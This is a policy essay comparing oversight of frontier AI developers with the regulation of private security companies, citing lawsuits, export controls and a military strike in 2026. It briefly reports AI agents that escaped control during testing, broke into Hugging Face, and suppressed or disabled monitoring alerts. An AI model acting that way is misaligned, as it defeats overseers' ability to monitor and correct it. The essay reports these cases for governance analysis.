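California relied on older, more general laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and the company's commercial arm. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two claims.

The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law can therefore give a voluntary promise legal force without any statute about AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety while it ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only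 27.

The second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with rights a whole community shares, and prosecutors have used the claim against polluters and opioid makers. One advantage of the claim in a case about an escaped agent is that Bonta does not need to show that any particular Californian suffered a loss. But a nuisance is normally ongoing, and OpenAI can answer that it has repaired the faults. Bonta argues in the complaint that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that he pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

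The state is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to repay money it improperly obtained, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every person the company misled, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases, the total could reach billions of dollars. In either case, the orders would probably matter more than the money. A judge who told OpenAI how to isolate its tests would be regulating them more closely than SB 53 does, and keeping agents inside the test network would also keep them out of foreign networks.

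OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and listed the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The objection has some merit because part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a developer that had looked less hard for escaped agents, or published less about them, would be harder to sue. But if the state can prove the gap between 80 incidents and 27, a penalty for that gap would punish OpenAI for failing to disclose incidents, not for disclosing them. Courts could reduce the disincentive to disclose by giving companies credit for prompt and complete reports when setting penalties.

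### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

The US federal government has no safety statute for frontier models, yet in June 2026 it took two of them off the market. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did.

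On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the American legal site Lawfare, concludes that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

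Export controls were designed for goods such as missile parts. They let the US Commerce Department require a licence to send certain technology abroad, and showing the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for some of Nvidia's chips in 2022. A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot easily establish every user's nationality, so a licence requirement can amount to a ban on the product.

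Lawfare's description seems right about the effect, but a proper licensing system would also have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November. American law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review. By contrast, when the Swiss foreign ministry banned Pilatus from servicing aircraft in the Gulf, the company could read the ministry's reasons and get a judge to overturn the ban.

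The White House accord of September changed none of this. The companies signed it just after seeing what the government could do to one of them.

Other governments can learn from June that they may not need a safety statute if they already control something a developer needs. Few can copy the American method, since export controls work mainly for the state where the company keeps its models, but any government can restrict its own market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes, including clearer information about how it used people's data. The authority relied on privacy law and had no AI safety rules. A country with an unimportant market would have had less success, because the developer could have stayed away.

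Such measures can also make other states more nervous. The Commerce Department did not have to tell foreign governments why it had stopped Anthropic's models. Without an explanation, officials in Beijing or Brussels could not tell whether the models were withdrawn because they were dangerous or to keep a valuable tool for Americans. A short notice of the reasons would itself have been a confidence-building measure, and it would have been easy in this case because the government already had the information.

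### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Some governments used their power as customers to make security companies join ICoCA, whereas the US Defense Department used its power to press Anthropic to drop restrictions on the use of its models. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

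After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The label can shut a company out of defence work, including work for other contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. It accepted the formula about lawful use but said the contract protected much the same limits. Within days, after public criticism, it had the wording on domestic surveillance tightened.

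Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's directive and one of the designations, finding that the government had likely punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. After the rulings, Anthropic could keep working for civilian agencies, but the Defense Department could exclude it from defence contracts.

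The department had a serious argument. Voters choose a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander cannot plan around a tool that its maker might withdraw mid-operation. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone. Both positions are respectable, and the department could have responded as a customer normally would, by buying elsewhere. The designation went much further by also threatening Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

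Security companies that refused to accept limits risked losing work from the State Department and Swiss embassies, whereas in 2026 an AI developer lost work after insisting on limits. Customers can write whatever standard they want into a contract, so relying on contracts does not ensure that the standard is a careful one.

The dispute also shows that Defense Department policy could conflict with a promise by an AI developer, like the one security companies make in their Code, to take reasonable steps against the misuse of its products. The obvious step for a developer is a contract term that rules out certain uses, and Hegseth's policy was to refuse such terms. Unless the department accepted an exception, the developer would have to choose between keeping the promise and keeping the customer. The department also depended less on Anthropic than the State Department had on Blackwater, since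 it had a replacement, at least nominally, within hours.

### Minab: a supplier that did not know

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's directive. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help officers pick targets. It reportedly still ran Claude, since the phase-out had just begun.

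One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, almost nine months into the inquiry, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This claim is hard to assess until the Pentagon releases the evidence.

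Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so although many officers presumably worked at the same time, each decision may have received little attention.

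Amodei's ignorance is easy to believe, because on a classified military network the government holds the logs and the developer may learn about a disaster from the news. After Minab, unlike after the Hugging Face break-in, the government had the facts, and neither of its suppliers could give the public a full account.

Under the law of state responsibility, the United States is responsible for the strike because American forces carried it out, whatever software they used. But preventing another such strike depends on knowing what went wrong. If Claude summarised an old report as though it were current, Anthropic would need to know that to correct the fault. If an officer ignored a correct warning on the screen, no change to the model would help.

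Anthropic's two contract limits would not have covered the case in any event. A human reportedly approved the strikes, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, and the target was outside the United States. Such limits exclude categories of use but do not address mistakes within the uses they permit.

Security companies are better placed than military AI suppliers to know what went wrong, because their own guards are at the scene and the company reports to the client. An AI supplier would need the reverse arrangement, in which the customer records the model's inputs and outputs and shows them to the supplier's security-cleared staff after a strike that kills civilians. The Defense Department already makes contractors report each time a guard fires a weapon. It could accept a similar duty to its software suppliers without publishing anything, though it would be giving evidence of the department's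 own mistakes to a company it may distrust.

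## 2023–2026: proposals to apply the security-company model to AI developers

The Montreux Document defines a private military and security company by the services it sells, whatever it calls itself. Read broadly, that definition may already cover Palantir, whose Maven system helped American officers pick targets in Iran. Some lawyers want to remove the doubt by extending the security industry's instruments to technology firms that do this kind of work. Other people would copy the design of those instruments for companies that don't sell security, which could include frontier model developers.

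Extending the Code to technology firms would cover different companies from a new instrument written for AI developers. The extended Code could govern a business that watches a border with drones, but not a laboratory whose agent escapes during a test, because the laboratory was not providing a security service. It would therefore not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which only an instrument written for AI developers could cover.

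### Extending the Code to technology firms

In *AI Broke the Code*, Lubin proposes that the Code define security services by their effects. The Code's current list of services includes intelligence and surveillance in support of armed forces, but he thinks its drafters still had armed men at a checkpoint in mind. Cloud platforms, satellite operators and data centres now also determine what an army can see and hit. His main example is Anduril, an American defence company whose Lattice software combines data from drones and other sensors to detect threats and respond to them. Some Anduril products move easily between commercial, police and military customers.

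A definition based on effects would make a cloud company a security provider when it hosts a targeting database but not when it hosts a shop's website. That is sensible in principle, but the company may not know what it is hosting. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, could not say whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. A company can hardly comply with a code that applies to it only because of effects it cannot see, so this definition would need an accompanying duty on customers to tell suppliers how they use their services.

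Lubin also wants duties that begin when engineers design a product. Paragraph 25 of the Code requires reasonable steps to prevent the misuse of goods and services, but by the time anyone misuses a surveillance tool, its designers have already decided what it records and whether an outsider can audit it. Lubin finds a basis for earlier duties in the same paragraph, which also covers goods and services "derived from" violations. If a company trained a model on data it had gathered unlawfully, this wording might require it to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed that remedy under consumer law in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

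His remaining proposal concerns what counts as a violation. Humanitarian law contains little on privacy or data, and human rights law lets governments restrict privacy for national security. The Code stops companies from citing national security to excuse crimes, but not from citing it to justify other intrusions. A company that fingerprints everyone in a refugee camp for a government may therefore break no rule that the Association could enforce.

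In *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, Vincent Bernard, a former adviser to the Association, proposes focusing on purchasing, because most security companies buy their technology instead of making it. Companies would review whether a new tool is lawful before using it, as Additional Protocol I already requires states to do with new weapons. Governments could require this review in licences. Bernard also wants broader definitions, more explicit protection for rights such as privacy, and practical rules that companies can put into their policies and training.

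The duties Lubin proposes for designers and those Bernard proposes for buyers depend on each other. A guard company in Nairobi cannot judge a face recognition system unless the developer discloses how often it misidentifies people, and a developer has little reason to disclose this unless buyers insist on it.

Better definitions will not help much with companies that do not join the Code. Bernard describes a task force in Haiti for which the government hired American contractors to use armed drones against gangs. Some sources say the drones may have killed up to 300 people between March and July 2025. The Code has covered the operation of weapons systems since its 2021 revision, so its existing definitions would cover such a contractor if it joined, whether by choice or because a customer required it.

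ICoCA has moved cautiously. Its strategic plan for 2024 to 2030 includes the goal of writing standards on new technology into the Code. With ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, it produced a toolkit for security companies, and in March 2025 it held an expert workshop. According to ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance*, the experts discussed a full revision of the Code and lighter changes, such as adding technical terms to existing articles or updating the indicators that staff use to assess companies. Changing the indicators would not require an amendment, which needs two-thirds of the votes in each pillar.

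Participants questioned whether "chasing" technology companies and forcing them into the Code would work, and noted that technology changes faster than anyone can revise a code. The Association left with only a commitment to "consider reviewing" the Code. That November, ICoCA (2025) still cited the toolkit partnership and the workshop as its progress.

This caution is understandable in a body with about ten employees. Its certificates depend on auditors whose knowledge of human rights was in doubt for years, and few of them could examine a targeting model. Membership would also make voting awkward, because a cloud company with a hundred times the combined revenue of the Association's guard firms would have one vote in the industry pillar. Such a company might also not want to share responsibility for a code about firearms.

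### Technology in the UN draft

The draft UN instrument on security companies already covers more services than the Code. Its revised fourth draft, from March 2025, included "satellite surveillance" among security services, along with intelligence work, transfers of military technology and support to armed forces in cyberspace or outer space. Bernard thinks this definition could cover services like Palantir's, but that most of the draft's other provisions still seem written for guards like those Blackwater employed in the 2000s.

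In 2026, Privacy International argued that the next draft, the revised fifth, left a significant gap on surveillance technology. The draft treats privacy mainly as a limit on what companies must disclose. Privacy International proposed giving privacy and data protection their own safeguards, much as the draft does for weapons. Delegations at the April session agreed that the text should be "future proof", but Privacy International thinks it does not even describe what companies do now.

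Lubin points out that some restrictions have also been loosened. Earlier drafts would have barred states from outsourcing functions including intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. The revised fourth draft would prohibit outsourcing combat, detention and interrogation, but it treats intelligence as a service for states to regulate. It therefore covers technology firms more clearly than the earlier drafts did, but with looser restrictions.

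### Copying the design for cyberspace

Buzatu and Siebens made the fullest case for copying the security industry's arrangements in *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (Stimson Center, 2024), a study of cyberspace. They call the combination of restatements of existing law, contracts, a code of conduct, industry standards and national legislation a "mosaic", and argue that it refutes the assumption that nobody can govern private operators in cyberspace. They contrast it with the UN's mercenary convention, which they found almost nobody enforces.

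They want to use the mosaic to carry out the UN's eleven voluntary norms on state behaviour in cyberspace. States would exchange information and help one another through a central platform, which governments, companies and civil society would oversee together. A platform much like this one was missing in July 2026, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. But their study does not discuss AI developers, and its proposal would need a rule for accidents that involve no state or criminal.

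Some of Buzatu and Siebens's evidence is weak. They cite 22 complaints in twelve months as a sign that more people were using the Code's complaints process, but the Association's totals for 2023 and 2024 are much lower. They also report that six companies had been found to have violated the Code since 2015, so the process could at least lead to a finding. According to the study, the Montreux Document Forum held no plenary or other in-person meetings between 2021 and 2024. States kept joining the document during that time without the meetings meant to help them apply it.

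Governments have already applied part of the security-company model to commercial hacking tools. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market for products such as Pegasus, the spyware that several governments have used against journalists. A voluntary code of practice followed in April 2025, covering states' conduct as both regulators and customers of this market. More than twenty governments supported it, most of them European. Israel, where Pegasus's maker NSO Group is based, was not among the first supporters. The process has since turned to good practice for the industry, in the same order that the Montreux Document for states led to the Code for security companies.

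The Pall Mall code draws on the UN's voluntary cyber norms, including one on reporting software flaws responsibly. It therefore has a weaker basis than the Montreux Document, which could restate binding treaties. However, spyware companies sell mostly to governments, so a group of careful governments could deny them a large part of their market.

It is unclear how far such a code should apply to a frontier developer. A general-purpose model that can break into a company's network has some of the same uses as a commercial hacking tool, but its developer sells it mainly for other work. Defenders also need models with these abilities to find flaws before criminals do. Rules on who may use a model's hacking abilities, and what records must be kept of that use, would fit a developer better than a rule on selling the whole model.

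### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which a new international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would supervise its own developers, and the organisation's inspectors would examine whether that government's laws and regulators met agreed standards for overseeing civilian AI.

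Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade, by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to such countries, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification. The plan borrows from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

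This would fill a gap in the security industry's arrangements. The Association certifies companies, but the Montreux Document Forum was never meant to judge governments, so a home state could support the document without licensing any companies. The proposal would also discourage developers from moving abroad, since one that left for a permissive country would lose its customers and perhaps its supply of chips.

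The threat would be much more credible against a small or middle-sized country that wanted to attract developers than against the United States or China. AI will soon have contributed to the design or manufacture of most goods, so refusing imports from an uncertified China would mean giving up a large share of world trade. The United States might not qualify either, since it has state laws and improvised export orders but no federal safety statute for frontier models. Governments would be tempted to set the standard low enough for both countries to pass. The plan also leaves out military AI, which causes much of the distrust between the two countries.

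### One model on the road in state C

The earlier example of the convoy in state C shows which of a security company's duties a developer could take over. Suppose state B's ministry now rents an AI model from a developer in state A to monitor the convoy's cameras and warn the guards of attackers. The model runs in a data centre in a fourth state, D. It wrongly flags a family's car as a threat, a guard fires, and two people die.

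B, the contracting state, has much the same duties as before. It could have required records of every warning and tests on local roads, where drivers may pass convoys more closely than in the developer's training data. It still has to make sure guards do not treat a warning as permission to shoot. If B's own soldiers had fired, the shooting would be B's act whatever software they used.

The home state, A, has more power to act than it did with guards, so it has less excuse for doing nothing. The developer's engineers and records are in A, where inspectors can reach them. A could find out within days whether other customers had received similar false warnings.

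C, the territorial state, loses the most power. It could refuse a guard a visa or require his employer to post a bond, but nobody from the developer has entered the country. C can license the guards and forbid them to use unapproved software, though it would struggle to tell what software they are using. D has no special role in the Montreux Document, which makes no provision for a security service that runs partly on a computer in another country. Yet D's courts may be the ones that can order the data centre to preserve the evidence.

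If the developer had published the model's weights and B had downloaded them, several duties would have no counterpart.

| Duty of a security company | Developer that runs the model itself | Developer that has released the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vet and train guards | Test the model for the task and place | Test before release, without knowing the task or place |
| Report incidents | Report from its own records | Depends on users, who hold the records |
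| Remove a guard who breaks the rules | Correct the model, withdraw it or cut off a user | No counterpart, since existing copies go on working |
| Answer for subcontractors | Set terms for firms that build on the model | Set licence terms that anonymous users can ignore |
| Obtain the territorial state's licence | Possible only if that state can block access | No practical counterpart |

Oversight of models with released weights depends almost entirely on what the developer and its home state do before release. A code that relied on incident reports and corrective action would do little to constrain the developers of these models, who include several of the strongest Chinese companies. Publishing the weights does let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission, a kind of access the security industry has never offered.

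### How far the comparison holds

The Montreux organisers could agree on a text within three years because so much of it restated existing law. A similar text would be quite easy to write for AI in war, since humanitarian law governs a strike whatever software the officers used. A text on laboratory accidents would have far less law to restate, because states still dispute how their general duties apply in cyberspace and no treaty specifies how a developer must test a model. It would have to consist mostly of good practices, which governments are free to ignore.

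The small number of frontier developers makes oversight easier. METR found twelve companies with published safety policies in late 2025, while the Association had 189 member companies by April 2026. An AI body with the Association's ten employees could assign almost one to each developer. However, while the Association loses little when a small firm leaves, an AI code without Meta or DeepSeek would not cover some of the world's most widely used models. If the AI body copied the Association's voting rules, five of the twelve developers could also block any change to the code.

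Governments, as customers, have less power over AI developers than over security companies. A security company in Baghdad could lose most of its business by losing one embassy contract, whereas Anthropic gave up its Defense Department contract instead of dropping its restrictions. Banks, hospitals and insurers might be better customers to build a regime on, because they would bear some of the losses if an AI agent went wrong. So far, their purchasing has not supported such a regime the way tenders in Iraq supported the Association.

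A security company can move to another country by registering an office and hiring local managers. A frontier developer needs data centres, large amounts of electricity and scarce chips, which tie it to a few places for years. This makes the developer easier to regulate than a security company, but its product is harder to control, because a thief can copy a model's weights onto a handful of drives, and a developer can train a model in one country and serve customers from another.

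Harm from AI is also less visible than a shooting by guards, which villagers know about even if they don't know where to complain. Outsiders had no comparable way to count the losses of control that California accuses OpenAI of not disclosing. Oversight of developers therefore has to begin with access to their records. The Association worked without such access for years and still relies mostly on what companies submit.

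The home states of the security companies that joined the Code were mostly allies. Britain and the United States also hired many of the same firms, so each gained when the other raised its standards. The United States and China are rivals, and each fears that a pause by its own developers would help the other's. Wagner, which the Code never covered, is a closer precedent than Blackwater for a company whose home state sees it as an instrument of power. But China helped adopt the Montreux Document in 2008, so it has not rejected this kind of text on principle.

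The comparison is weakest for irreversible harm. The Association acts almost entirely after an incident, through investigation, mediation, corrective action and suspension. That is tolerable when the worst case is a massacre like Nisour Square, terrible as it was, because other guards can learn from it, but not when a model could help start an epidemic. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is also irreversible, even if the harm comes years later. For such risks, an instrument would need to require permission in advance. The Montreux Document's advice on licensing includes a version of this, but the Code does not.

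### The case for binding limits first

Critics of the whole approach think it should first ask whether the work ought to be outsourced. Lubin proposes improvements to the Code, but observes that it assumes outsourcing is inevitable and asks whether companies should be doing some of this work at all. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that tracks spyware, went further in its *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026). It called on states to stop relying on the private sector for digital operations, arguing that outsourcing without accountability had allowed mercenary spyware to spread. The working group devoted a report to technology and mercenaries that September.

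Applied to frontier AI, the argument is that a developer that stops alone loses ground to one that doesn't. This helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their safety frameworks. Governments face the same pressure from one another. A voluntary code cannot remove this pressure, because the company or country with the most to gain from leaving is free to leave. Only a limit that all the main states accept and can verify would let each of them hold back without falling behind.

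Voluntary rules may also make that limit harder to reach. Governments can point to a code when asked why they have no law, as the European Union's representative did with the Montreux Document. Meanwhile, companies build businesses that a later ban would have to shut down, and a ban is easier to agree on before an industry exists. The UN draft on security companies may be an example. It was once meant to keep intelligence collection in the hands of states, but by 2025 so many companies were selling it that the aim had become to regulate them. Nobody has shown that the Code caused this change, and disagreement among states over what counted as a state function played a part.

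Defenders of voluntary rules answer that these prepare for binding ones by giving officials experience and lawmakers wording they can borrow. UN experts on business and human rights reported that states were increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. California's SB 53 fits this pattern, making safety frameworks enforceable sixteen months after companies promised them in Seoul.

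The security industry's record supports this answer within countries. Switzerland made membership of the Association a legal duty in 2015, five years after companies signed the Code. That would have been much harder if the Association had not already existed. The Defense Department also wrote industry standards into its contracts. The record between countries is poor. The negotiators of the UN draft borrowed from the Montreux Document and the Code, but almost eighteen years after Montreux they had still not agreed whether their text would be binding.

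The charge that voluntary rules caused this delay is harder to prove. Britain and the United States had stayed out of the mercenary convention long before the Montreux Document, and in 2010 they voted against even discussing a new treaty. Montreux gave them a respectable reason to refuse one, which may have made refusing politically easier, but they would probably have refused anyway. Without Montreux, the most likely result was neither a treaty nor a code.

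Autonomous weapons offer a second test. States adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles on them in 2019 and continued discussions. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the experts' final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though the text did not reflect all the progress they had made. Two months later, governments agreed to draft an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding. The non-binding work had produced a text to negotiate from, but this took seven years, and armies kept buying and using these weapons during that time.

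Advocates of binding limits have to explain how they would persuade the United States and China to sign, and how each would verify the other's compliance. If either refused, the competition between them would continue. But the advocates are right that delay is riskier with AI than it was with private guards. Guards' rifles changed little in the years between the Code and the Swiss law, whereas a developer may release several generations of models in that time. A home state that wants to forbid one of those models has to act before the model's weights are public.
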